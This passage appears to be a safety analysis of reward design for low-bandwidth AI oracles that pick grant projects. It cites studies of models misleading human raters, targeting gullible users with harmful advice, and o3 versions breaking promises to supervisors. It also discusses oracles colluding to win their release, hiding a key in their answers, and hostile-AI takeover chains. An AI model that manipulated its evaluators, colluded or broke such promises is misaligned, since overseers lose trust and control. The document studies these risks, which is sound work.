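Liang and colleagues want people to see the results before judging, because they worry about an AI that talks people into expecting too much. Farquhar and colleagues want people to judge the plan instead, because they worry about an AI that brings about misleading results by means nobody understands. They discuss the Princeton study and argue that for superhuman systems it will be safer to use foresight and to deal with flattery by other means.

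An oracle that only gives a number from the action list cannot flatter anyone, so foresight approval is less open to manipulation here than with a chatbot. The reason to wait is instead that the overseers may not know about the arsenic and would learn about it from a few years of results.

The foundation can use both actual results and estimates. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts actual rewards for a fixed number of steps, then adds the overseer's estimate of everything after that. Armstrong's rule does the same when the verdict comes early. At the end of year one, the judges score what has happened so far and estimate the rest.

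In the camera game, the right number of steps for the agent to look ahead depended on how accurate the overseer's foresight was. When that foresight was perfect, an agent that looked only one step ahead did what the designers wanted, while one that looked much further ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers made the foresight less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. This suggests that the foundation should judge familiar projects early, because people can predict how they will go, and wait longer to judge unfamiliar ones. Unfortunately, people are also least likely to notice that something has interfered with the score when a project is unfamiliar.

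The judges' estimate has to be fairly accurate to change the oracle's choice. If the choice is between the wells and the school meals, and after one year the judges see a 20% chance that the wells will go wrong, their estimate of the wells' final score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 5 = 65. The oracle still chooses the wells, because the meals score 60. Its choice changes only if the judges put the risk above about 27%. Laboratory tests of the water in the first year could give the judges a much better estimate without two more years of waiting. The foundation would have to announce the tests before asking its question, because the oracle can respond only to a verdict that it expects.

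## Judges who err or can be influenced

The oracle names the project with the highest expected score, so a judge's mistake can change its choice only if the oracle can predict it. Random errors therefore have no effect on the choice, but a predictable bias, such as a fondness for projects with good photographs, makes the oracle look for whatever the judges will overrate. Influence is worse, because the project changes the judges or who enters the score, and the oracle may choose it for that reason.

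### Random errors

A project's true value is the score the judges would give it with all the facts and unlimited time. The judges scored project 5 at 64, 70 and 82, so at least two of them were wrong about its true value. If each judge's error averages zero for every project, each project's expected score equals its expected true value, so an oracle that forecasts well will name the same project as it would if the judges were perfect.

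Random errors slow down an oracle that has to learn from its rewards. If the judges' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average of *k* judges has a standard deviation of σ/√*k*. With σ = 12, this is 6.9 points for three judges and 3.5 for twelve, so halving the error takes four times as many judges. Adding judges soon stops being worthwhile, because it doesn't reduce the variation caused by the project's own luck. If that luck has a standard deviation of 20, the variance of the reward is 448 with three judges and about 405 with thirty. With ten times as many judges, the oracle would need only about 10% fewer episodes.

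The square-root rule also fails when judges share their errors. Thirty judges who all read the same misleading report will be as wrong as three. If half the variance of each judge's error comes from a shared source, even an unlimited panel will have an error of about 8.5 points. This shared error does not affect the oracle's choice unless the oracle could have predicted it, in which case it is a bias.

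### Projects that look better than they are

Suppose the expected score of every project is within *e* points of its true value. Write *v* for a project's true expected value and *s* for its expected score. If the oracle names project *a* although project *b* is the best, then

*v*(*a*) ≥ *s*(*a*) − *e* ≥ *s*(*b*) − *e* ≥ *v*(*b*) − 2*e*.

The outer steps hold because every expected score is within *e* of the true value, and the middle step holds because the oracle chose *a* for having the highest expected score. The chosen project's true value is therefore within 2*e* of the best project's.

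If the judges' scores can be off by 10 points (*e* = 10), the foundation can lose up to 20 points. For example, the best project might be worth 75 but score 65 because its results are dull, while a project worth 56 scores 66 because its director is charming. The oracle then names the second project, and the foundation loses 19 points. Even with perfect scores, the best of eight projects is worth only 14 points more on average than a random one when their values have a standard deviation of 10. The foundation therefore has no guarantee of doing better than a lottery, although its usual loss will be much smaller than the worst case.

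The judges' bias causes a loss only if it differs between projects. The loss is at most the amount by which the judges overrate *a* minus the amount by which they overrate *b*, so judges who give every project 10 points too many do no harm. If the oracle's forecasts of the scores are also wrong by up to *d* points, the bound becomes 2(*e* + *d*).

The *Contest* entry about finding the passage of an AI safety plan most worth studying is a clear example of this fault because it rewards apparent insight. The only reply its author received was that this would remain a problem until people could measure actual insight. Researchers may feel they have made more progress with a passage that inspires an elegant but mistaken theory than with one that reveals a small, real flaw after three months of tedious checking. Nobody knows *e* in such a case, because measuring it would require the true values,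 which people would use as the reward if they had them.

Experts could spend much longer judging a few past projects and compare their verdicts with the original ones. This would show the typical error, but the bound depends on the largest error on the list, which an oracle has an incentive to find.

### How people score results

Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, matters less here than it might seem. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but relieves pain and adds five years of life. The students rated this decision 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, though the doctor knew the same things in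 both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

Many of the students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. People who read about a success rated the decision higher than people who read about a failure, by 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. Even among people who said the outcome should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

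It is a mistake to let the outcome count when assessing a doctor's judgement, but Dai's judges are supposed to let it count because their job is to score the consequences. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results is reasonable when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive, and both conditions fit the oracle well.

The oracle may pass over the best project if the judges start scoring how wise the choice was. Suppose half of each score reflects the results and half reflects how sensible the project looked at the start. An odd project that looks like a 30 but should achieve 80 then has an expected score of 55. A conventional project that looks like a 60 and should achieve 65 has an expected score of 62.5, so the oracle chooses the conventional one. The foundation can reduce this risk by asking the judges only what happened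 and not showing them the original proposal.

Comparison actions can also bias judges. When Baron and Hershey described gambles to people, they rated a choice more highly if the rejected option had turned out badly. Judges who see the comparison project fail may therefore raise the chosen project's score. If the reward also subtracts the comparison project's score, that failure counts twice. Using separate judges for the two projects would prevent this.

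Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, summarise a large body of research showing that managers' ratings of staff cluster near the middle of the scale and are often too lenient. Squeezing all ratings evenly towards the middle does no harm, because the reward is still a fixed multiple of the true value plus a constant. But leniency that applies only to failures encourages the oracle to gamble. Suppose the judges are unwilling to give any project less than 30. A project with an even chance of being worth 100 or 0 is worth 50 on average but has an expected score of 65, so the oracle prefers it to one certain to be worth 60.

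### Models that learned to please their raters

The best-known evidence that training can exploit human judges comes from chatbots. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to an automatic stand-in for human ratings. They then asked people to check the models' work, allowing three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

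Training raised the share of the models' answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed the share that were correct. People also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the models were trained and 65% afterwards. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

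Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026). They report that the training code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The automatic rater did not see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model could do little except guess and argue well.

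They repaired one of the three set-ups by using a newer model and giving both the model and the rater the whole story instead of a cut version. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, so part of the original finding may still hold. They accept that models have an incentive to mislead the people who rate them, and question only how strongly it affects ordinary training.

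The flaw they found is a warning that a rater who cannot see the facts will reward whatever sounds good, though one who can see them may reward the truth. Judges who read only a project's final report are like the rater without the story. The oracle can't write them a persuasive argument, because it returns only a number, but it can choose the team that writes the most persuasive reports. The foundation would do better to pay for site visits than for more judges.

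Replacing the judges with AI models does not remove the problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes models that repaired flawed answers with and without a user's comment on what was wrong. They fixed the flaw less often without the comment, yet automated judges consistently preferred those repairs when a large model had made them. With data from real users, the judges did so for a small model too. The users knew something the judges could not detect, just as people who drink from the foundation's wells may notice a problem that no reader of the accounts would find. Adding more copies of one AI judge would not help, because they would share the same bias.

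A system trained on ratings can learn to exploit a weakness that only a few judges have. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were gullible and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their drug use or other harmful plans. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

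Suppose judges score 98% of projects perfectly and overrate the other 2% by 50 points. Their average error is only one point, but a list of eight projects has a 15% chance of containing at least one overrated project, and a list of 100 has an 87% chance. If the list contains an overrated project, an oracle that can predict the judges' scores will name one unless an accurately rated project scores even higher.

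Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation. Adding ordinary safety training reduced it only a little but improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could give people false confidence. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. The users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how common such effects would be among real people.

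### Projects that change the judges

In another of these experiments, the advice changed the person giving the rating. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and therefore tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it is structured much like Dai's proposal, where people set the reward after living through the action's effects.

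Suppose project 7 pays for talks and articles about charity in the city where the judges live. A year later, the judges may have adopted the organisers' views and give the project 90, though they would have given the same results 50 before it began. The 2*e* bound doesn't help here, because the project determines the error. If the error can reach 100 points, the bound allows a loss of 200 on a scale that ends at 100.

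A change in the judges is not always corruption, since the talks may have taught them something true. In that case, 90 is the better score. No formula can decide between people's old standards and their new ones. The foundation can at least have the judges write down what would count as success before the oracle answers, or choose judges who live elsewhere.

A project could also let its supporters set the score, for instance by giving its director control of the office that records it. An upper limit on the reward makes this much less attractive to the oracle. Suppose an honest project would score 75, and a rival would score 60 but has some chance of letting its supporters enter the score. If the highest possible score is 100, the oracle prefers the rival only if that chance is above 37.5%. If the supporters could enter 10,000, a chance of about 0.15% would be enough. A limit can't help when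 the supporters are nearly certain to gain control of the score, or when the rival is almost as good as the honest project.

### A hostile AI that pays the oracle

In the most extreme form of influence, a hostile AI that has won could reward the oracle for having steered people away from the action that would have stopped it. A commenter called cousin_it raised this objection to "Consequentialist" in *Contest*.

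Suppose that if people take the protective action, the year passes quietly, and the judges, who see only the action's drawbacks, give it a score of 40. If people do anything else, the hostile AI wins with probability 0.9 and enters a score of 100, and otherwise the judges give 50. The expected reward is then 95 for advising against the protective action and 40 for recommending it, so the oracle advises against it.

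Part of the problem is that judges can't see a disaster that didn't happen. If they knew what the protective action had prevented, they could give it 100, and no other action could earn more. But they would have to give full marks for an uneventful year based on an argument about what might have happened. If they were willing to do that, other projects could also earn high scores by claiming to have prevented disasters.

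Several replies in the thread are relevant to the objection, although most concerned oracles that write long answers. One commenter questioned whether the hostile AI would reward the oracle at all. In the case under discussion, it would have to give up something in its own world to gain an advantage in a different possible world, where people had read the oracle's answer. A similar doubt applies to the low-bandwidth case, since by the time the reward is due the hostile AI has already won and has nothing more to gain from the oracle. But entering a number takes it almost no effort, and the oracle only needs to think that the reward is likely.

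Another reply was that cousin_it was too categorical in concluding that nobody should use high-bandwidth oracles, because the conclusion depends on the probabilities. This is persuasive for ordinary decisions. If the chance that any listed project leads to such a takeover within the year is at most one in a million, and scores are capped at 100, the possibility of a takeover can change an expected score by at most 0.0001 points, so it could affect the choice only between projects that are almost exactly equal. The reply is much weaker for a government asking which policy would best protect it from hostile AI.

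cousin_it suggested using only oracles that look a short way ahead. An oracle that gets its reward after a month can gain only from an AI that wins within the month. The cost is that the judges then miss slower harms, such as the arsenic in the wells, and cousin_it expected that people would be tempted to use longer ranges to get more power.

A commenter on a related entry proposed a box that destroys itself if anyone tampers with it, leaving the oracle with a reward that people had set beforehand. If that reward is zero, the oracle in the example expects at most 5 points from letting the hostile AI win, so it recommends the protective action, from which it expects 40. This answers the objection only if the box would withstand an AI powerful enough to defeat everyone else and the oracle believes it would.

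### Disasters that leave no score

A disaster that destroys the means of scoring can distort an oracle's choices even if it doesn't benefit the oracle, because it leaves no score to learn from. Dai raised this problem for oracles that predict crimes. In a *Contest* entry about predicting future newspapers and journals, Dai also warned that doing so might give people a false sense of security.

For example, suppose project X has a 10% chance of bankrupting the foundation before anyone enters a score, and otherwise scores 85. Project Y always scores 80. Recorded scores for projects like X will average 85, so an oracle that learns only from those scores will choose X. If a bankruptcy counted as zero, X would average 76.5 and the oracle would choose Y.

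If 100 foundations each chose ten projects like X in a row, about 35 would survive, each with an average score of 85. Anyone who surveyed the survivors would conclude that the oracle gave excellent advice.

Dai and another commenter found ways to get some information despite this blind spot. Dai noticed that if an attack on the oracle might fail, the feedback survives in some cases. A predicting oracle would therefore forecast a failed attack, which people could treat as a warning if they remembered that the real attack might well succeed. An oracle that returns only a project number gives no such warning.

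The other idea was to choose at random how much to spend on defence and have the oracle predict the amount. Suppose a coin toss decides between a large budget and a small one, and the oracle's feedback survives 90% of the time with the large budget but 30% of the time with the small one. Of the cases where the feedback survives, 75% had the large budget. An oracle trained on these cases will predict the large budget with 75% confidence instead of 50%, which shows that the danger is real and that the money helps. People could have the oracle choose this forecast from a short list of percentages. But it would need many earlier cases to learn from, and attacks that could destroy a foundation are rare.

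### Hiding the oracle's choice

Judges who know that a superhuman adviser picked a project may look harder for its strengths. Dai's "Overlooked Comment" entry avoids this by hiding the oracle's comment among random ones. This is easy because comments already exist and take a minute to read. To do the same with projects, the foundation would have to fund several and keep both the teams and the judges from learning which one the oracle picked.

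The contestant James Miller worked out a more thorough version. People describe a million possible experiments, and the oracle ranks them all by how much practical knowledge each would produce. The ranking goes to a computer program, which picks three experiments at random and reveals only which three it picked. It stores the oracle's order for those three and a shuffled list of the oracle's top ten, and deletes everything else. People carry out the three experiments, and independent experts rank the results. The program reveals what it stored only after the experts have finished. The oracle earns a positive score only if its order matches the experts'.

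Miller wanted the secrecy because people running an experiment might be influenced by knowing that the oracle had picked it, and the oracle would take this into account. He also pointed out that people could run the three experiments before switching the oracle on, provided they could keep the results from it. That would help if the oracle doubted that they would run them afterwards.

The design guards unusually well against the oracle influencing its judges. People choose at random which experiments to run, so the oracle cannot bring about one that would change the experts' minds. If the random selection includes an experiment that lets someone seize control of the reward, that person can set it to the maximum whatever the ranking was, so the oracle gains nothing by ranking that experiment highly. But the design does not remove predictable bias. If the experts prefer spectacular results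 to useful ones, the oracle will rank the spectacular experiments first.

The top-ten list is a weak point. Ten names from a list of a million can carry about 178 bits, more than enough for the 128-bit key in the eavesdropper example. The reward also gives the oracle very little incentive to report its real top ten, because the chance that a random draw of three includes any of them is about 3 in 100,000. An oracle with some other reason to promote ten particular experiments could put them at the top and lose at most 0.003% of its expected reward.

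A short list largely solves this problem. With eight projects and one stored favourite, the oracle's answer reveals three bits, and the order of the three tested projects adds fewer than three more. The favourite is among the tested projects in three draws out of eight. But the foundation has to pay for three random projects before it learns which one the oracle prefers. That might suit a laboratory with many cheap experiments, but not a foundation that can fund only one project.

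### Choosing the panel

A panel can limit influence as well as random error, depending on how the foundation combines the scores. If a project wins over one of three judges, that judge can move the average by up to 33 points. The median, or middle score, is safer because it always lies between the two honest judges' scores.

But the median can also discard the score of the one judge who has noticed a problem. Suppose two judges give the wells 80, and the third, who has tested the water, gives them 5. An oracle that predicts these scores will choose the school meals, which score 60, if it is rewarded by the average (55), but will choose the wells if it is rewarded by the median (80). The judges could discuss their evidence before scoring so that the test results can change the others' minds, but a persuasive judge with a bad argument could then change them too.

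The foundation can also draw the judges by lot from a large pool after the project has finished. If the nurse training scheme has hired 3 of the 300 people in the pool, a randomly drawn judge has a 1% chance of being one of them. Their bias can raise the scheme's expected score by at most one point, which an ordinary 2*e* bound can handle. If the foundation had named its three judges at the start, the scheme could have hired all of them. A lottery does not protect against a project that changes the opinions of the whole pool.

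### How much influence a reward can withstand

Nicolas Della Penna's *Beyond Self-Resolution* (July 2026) contains a theorem about advisers who can affect their own evaluation. Advice is supposed to change what people do, but it should not change the standard by which they judge the adviser. The theorem quantifies the loss when advice changes that standard.

It compares two verdicts on the same decision. The adviser can affect the reference verdict only through the decision itself. The actual verdict determines the adviser's reward. Let ε be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of verdicts, given the same decision. If ε is 0.03, for example, the chance that a project scores above 70 can differ by at most three percentage points. Let *L* be the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward.

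Suppose that under the reference verdict an honest adviser earns at least γ more, on average, than it could by giving any dishonest advice. Della Penna proves that under the actual verdict this advantage shrinks by at most 2*L*ε. Honesty therefore remains the best policy if

γ > 2*L*ε.

If the adviser also has an outside interest in the decision, worth up to *D*, its average reward for honesty must exceed its average reward for dishonesty by more than *D* + 2*L*ε.

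The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the 2*e* bound. The actual verdict can make the reward for honest advice too low by up to *L*ε and the reward for dishonest advice too high by the same amount. Della Penna shows by example that both can happen at once, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Half of the loss can come from an adviser changing the verdict, and the other half from an adviser pandering to a bias the evaluator already has.

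In the foundation's case, the reference verdict could come from a panel that no project can influence, perhaps one in another country. Scores run from 0 to 100, so *L* = 100 if the score is the reward. If the best project is at least 10 points better than any other, the foundation is safe as long as ε is below 0.05.

That condition is demanding because a small shift in every score can make ε large. If scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 7, raising all of them by one point gives an ε of about 0.06. The theorem then allows for a loss of more than 11 points, while the simpler 2*e* bound allows for only two. The theorem is more useful when a project has a small chance of corrupting the verdict completely. A 3% chance that someone replaces the score with 100 gives an ε of at most 0.03, whatever the scores would otherwise have been.

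The theorem takes γ as given. Ordinary forecast scores can't reliably provide γ when people always follow the advice, but simply giving the adviser a share of the result can. The theorem also assumes that payments have a limit, and it does not cover advisers who collude.

Doubling the reward makes an outside interest relatively less important, but it does not solve the problem, because it doubles both the reward for honesty and the gain from manipulation. If γ is smaller than 2*L*ε to begin with, larger rewards only make manipulation more rewarding.

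People can audit verdicts by using the reference verdict with probability *p* and the actual verdict the rest of the time, which reduces the difference from ε to (1 − *p*)ε. With no outside interest, honesty is then the best policy if *p* is above 1 − γ/(2*L*ε). The foundation with a 10-point gap would need to audit just over one project in six if ε is 0.06, and more than half of them if ε is 0.1.

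An audit can also be a later verdict. The wells score 80 after one year and 5 after three, while the school meals score 60 both times. If the foundation waits three years with probability *p* and otherwise scores after one, the expected reward for naming the wells is 80 − 75*p*. The oracle chooses the meals once *p* is above about 27%. At that threshold, the average wait is about a year and a half instead of three years.

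The foundation must draw the lot for an audit after the oracle has answered, and the odds of an audit must not depend on which project the oracle chose. Otherwise the oracle could pick a project that people were unlikely to audit. The episode must also stay open until the audit is over, because if the oracle's reward is final after one year, nothing an auditor finds in year three can affect it.

People also need some assurance that ε is small. Comparing the two panels' verdicts on past projects can reveal influence, but Della Penna argues that for rich verdicts no practical number of comparisons can prove that the influence is very small. The assurance has to come from how people build the process, for instance from keeping the judges' information, staff and computers separate from the project's. He adds that using the same AI model under two names does not make its verdicts independent.

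All of this depends on having a panel that the project cannot influence. The nurse training scheme will not influence a panel in another country. A hostile AI that controlled the world could influence every panel, including the auditors, so no audit rate would help.

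## Keeping one choice separate from the next

The foundation's staff screen one list at a time, but they consult the oracle every year, and two projects that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Suppose this year's list includes a proposal to hand the foundation's records to an outside contractor, and next year's will include a proposal to let the same contractor run the scoring. Both would save money, and neither looks dangerous. But if the oracle chooses both, the contractor can enter whatever score it likes.

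Whether the oracle would plan such a pair depends on how far ahead it seeks reward. Suppose an honest project scores 75 in either year, the records project scores 60, and a grateful contractor would enter 100 the next year for the project that put it in charge of scoring. An oracle that wants only this year's reward names the honest project, because 75 is more than 60. An oracle that adds up both years names the records project, because 60 + 100 is more than 75 + 75. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer, and not about the state of the world after many questions.

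That condition stops the oracle from planning the pair, but the staff can still end up funding both projects. If the records project is the best on this year's list, the oracle will name it on its own merits. Next year it will name the scoring project, because that project now earns 100 within the year. The staff therefore have to check each new list against everything they have already funded.

### Two halves of one answer

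Two oracles that answer during the same wait can cause similar trouble, even if each maximizes only its own current reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust any message of up to five bits but need ten bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They are tempted to ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle then picks from 32 safe entries, but the 1,024 combinations of those entries aren't necessarily all safe.

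If people can check the first half of an answer by itself, they can run the first oracle, reward it and shut it down before they start the second. The first oracle then has nothing to gain from what the second one does. If people can check only the complete answer, both rewards are still undecided when the second oracle replies. Each oracle can supply half of a message that gets them both released, and expects more reward from that than from an honest half. They may not need to communicate, since each only has to predict what the other would do, which is easier if they are copies of the same system. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that using several low-bandwidth oracles is safe only if people settle each one's answer and reward before asking the next.

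A choice between actions is hard to split in this way. Suppose the foundation sorts 1,024 proposals into 32 folders of 32. One oracle names a folder, and another names a project in it. Naming a folder has no consequences until a project is funded, so the foundation might fund a random project from the folder, wait a year, reward the first oracle for the result and then ask the second. But the first oracle would then name the folder with the highest average value. It would choose a folder of 32 projects worth 60 each over a folder with 31 projects worth 50 and one worth 95, which averages about 51, so the second oracle could not choose the project worth 95.

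The foundation could instead reward the first oracle with the score of the project that the second one picks. This would give the first oracle the right incentive, but it would also leave its reward undecided until after the second oracle answers, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against.

### What it costs to wait

If results take a week, as in the stock-picking question, people can settle each reward before asking the next question and ask about 50 questions a year. If results take a year, they can ask only one question a year, so a foundation that makes twenty grants a year could use its oracle for only one of them. If results take ten years, they can ask one question a decade.

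People would be tempted to ask several questions at once. If they ask *r* questions a year, wait *T* years for each verdict and allow *b* bits per answer, then about *r* × *T* × *b* bits of answers will be awaiting a verdict at any time. The table uses lists of eight projects, so *b* is 3.

| Arrangement | Questions a year | Wait in years | Bits open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foundation, one grant a year | 1 | 1 | 3 |
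| The same, with ten-year verdicts | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| A hundred foundations, one grant a year each | 100 | 1 | 300 |
| One foundation, twenty grants a year, ten-year verdicts | 20 | 10 | 600 |

Only the first arrangement stays within a limit of five bits. The answers in the last two could carry the whole 128-bit key from the eavesdropper example. If the hundred foundations took turns to stay within the limit, each would get one question a century. These totals matter less if the projects are unrelated and no outsider can see all the answers, but the foundations would have to make sure of both.

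sandfort's scheme, in which nine questions in ten end at once with a reward of zero, makes the rule easier to follow. On average, the foundation could ask ten questions before one of them started a ten-year wait. Foresight approval also helps, since overseers who settle the reward within a month allow twelve questions a year.

Another idea is to ask several oracles the same question and compare their answers. A contestant in *Contest* suggested this for mathematical proofs, reasoning that honest oracles would agree and dishonest ones would each lie differently. A commenter replied that dishonest oracles might agree too, because the same lie may earn each of them the most reward. This objection seems even stronger when the oracles choose from a list of eight projects. If project 3 would let someone set every oracle's reward to the maximum, all the oracles will name project 3, and their agreement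 will look like evidence that they are honest.

### A chain of oracles

cousin_it's objection about a hostile AI that pays the oracle becomes more serious when many oracles overlap in time. cousin_it noticed this while discussing an entry of their own for the counterfactual oracle. In that entry, people promise that if the oracle's answer stays hidden, they will spend the next week watching events and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts the message, which might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

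People who wanted to see further ahead could link such oracles together by having each week's message quote that week's oracle, which predicts the next week's message. cousin_it called this a "bucket brigade" and thought it a bad idea. If a hostile AI wins in ten years, it can write the last message itself, and its words then pass back through about 520 weekly predictions to the present. The people who read and follow them may make its victory more likely. This can happen even if no oracle in the chain is hostile or cares about anything beyond its own week.

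The obvious precaution is never to use an oracle during the period that another oracle is predicting. cousin_it objected that everyone in the world would have to comply, and that people today would be safe only if people in the future complied too. After a reply from another commenter, cousin_it proposed a narrower rule. Whenever an oracle that looks *N* days ahead has an erasure, people stop using oracles for *N* days, and insurance covers the cost of going without. The oracle always predicts a world in which an erasure kept its answer hidden. Under this rule, people in that world use no oracles for those *N* days, so they can't pass on a message from further in the future.

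A low-bandwidth oracle has no erasures, so its users need Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule of settling one reward before asking the next question. A short list also weakens the chain, because a chain can carry no more information than its most limited link. If the list has eight proposals, a future AI can influence which one people carry out, but it cannot send them instructions or arguments.

A hostile AI may still be able to influence a choice made many years before it controls any rewards. Suppose the foundation asks a question every year and waits ten years for each verdict. The oracle that answers in year 9 gets its reward in year 19. A hostile AI may control the rewards by then, and the reward it is expected to give can sway the choice in year 9. The project that people choose in year 9 may affect who sets the year-0 oracle's reward in year 10, so the expected effect of that project can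 sway the choice in year 0. Each step needs a listed project that happens to serve this purpose, which is unlikely with eight ordinary proposals. But the simpler case that cousin_it raised against Dai's entry needs only one step.

### What training finds

The single-episode condition is simple to write down. It is less clear that anyone can train an oracle to satisfy it.

This came up in *Contest* under an entry by Evan Hubinger. His counterfactual oracle would predict how a person would answer a question after asking the same oracle smaller questions. Dai asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the main answer easier to predict. Hubinger proposed taking each answer's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, and subtracting the average loss on the other questions in the same group. The adjusted losses would always add up to zero, so an AI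 trying to reduce their total could gain nothing by coordinating its answers.

Hubinger himself pointed out that this would make no difference to training. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts each of the network's weights in whichever direction reduces the loss. The loss here is ℓ(θ) − *c*, where θ stands for the weights and *c* is the average loss on the other questions. A separate copy of the network answers those questions, so adjusting θ does not change *c*. The slope of the loss, which determines the adjustments, is therefore ℓ′(θ) with or without *c*. Hubinger took this to illustrate that gradient descent does not distinguish a model whose objective covers one episode from a model whose objective covers many.

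The foundation would face this problem if it trained its oracle on old decisions. One network might maximize only this year's score, while another maximizes the total over all future years. The old decisions are unconnected, so neither network can improve a later score by giving a worse answer now. Both networks give the same answers, earn the same rewards and receive the same adjustments. Their answers start to differ only when the foundation asks real questions year after year.

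Paul Christiano objected to the contest's framing, in which entrants worked out which answers would earn the most reward and assumed that the oracle would give them. He called this "a doomed game" and wanted to "reason from selection" instead. He wanted an argument that some model in the available class has the desired property and that training will find that model. He did not accept the argument that manipulation earns no reward and so the model won't manipulate.

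Dai observed that this was an objection to the whole set-up of the contest, which asked people to reason from incentives. Christiano replied that the objection is strongest for incentives where the actions that would earn a reward differ from the behaviour that training would select.

In Christiano's picture of ordinary training, people collect data and then look for the model that would have predicted those data best, rather than the one that would score best if deployed. A model that would make the world more predictable gets no credit for that, because the data are already fixed. This is mildly reassuring about an oracle trained on old decisions, because its training doesn't reward plans that span several episodes, though it doesn't remove them either.

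### Hidden incentives

The reassurance weakens if people select among oracles based on live results. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike demonstrated the danger in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In their simplest experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between "cooperate" and "defect". Defecting always raised its reward in the current round and lowered it in the next. The researchers set the agent to value only the current round, so it should always have defected.

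They then added an outer loop that trained a population of such agents and periodically replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Many of the agents learned to cooperate. Each agent's own learning rule still looked only one round ahead, but the outer loop compared results over many rounds, and agents that cooperate earn more over that longer period. The researchers could reduce the effect by moving agents between environments, so that an agent did not face the consequences of its own earlier choices.

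A foundation could build the same loop by accident. Suppose it tries five oracles for ten years each and keeps the one with the best average score. Each reward covers one year, but the choice of oracle depends on all ten, so it favours an oracle whose early projects made good scores easier to get in later years. Rotating the oracles between foundations every year would work like moving the agents between environments, as long as the foundations had little effect on one another.

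### Models that aim at the reward

Since then, researchers have started to measure how traits spread during reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a language model, borrows from population genetics. Its forecasts combine how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how well the behaviour scores. If the behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's answers, and those answers have an average advantage Ā over the group they belong to, then in each batch the behaviour gains a log-weight of

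Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Suppose there are only two behaviours and the better one scores *g* standard deviations above the other. Their average advantages are then (1 − π)*g* and −π*g*, and the log-odds of the better behaviour rise by 2κη*g*π(1 − π) per batch. At that rate, a behaviour in half of all answers spreads about 25 times as fast as a behaviour in 1% of them. If *g* is zero, neither behaviour spreads.

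For Hubinger's two kinds of model, *g* is zero. If a network that optimizes for one year's score and one that optimizes for every year's score give the same answers in training, their proportions don't change under this formula. The operators then get whichever kind was more common before reinforcement learning began.

The desire for reward is different because it can help a model score well. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training.

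*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every kind of task, while a trick suited to one kind earns reward only there. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. When the starting rate and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where reward-seeking begins to dominate is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate therefore means that variety must increase by about the same factor for reward-seeking to dominate.

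Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in a large model. A model that seeks a good grade behaves the same as one that seeks to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented memos, articles and papers, thousands in all. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

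They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

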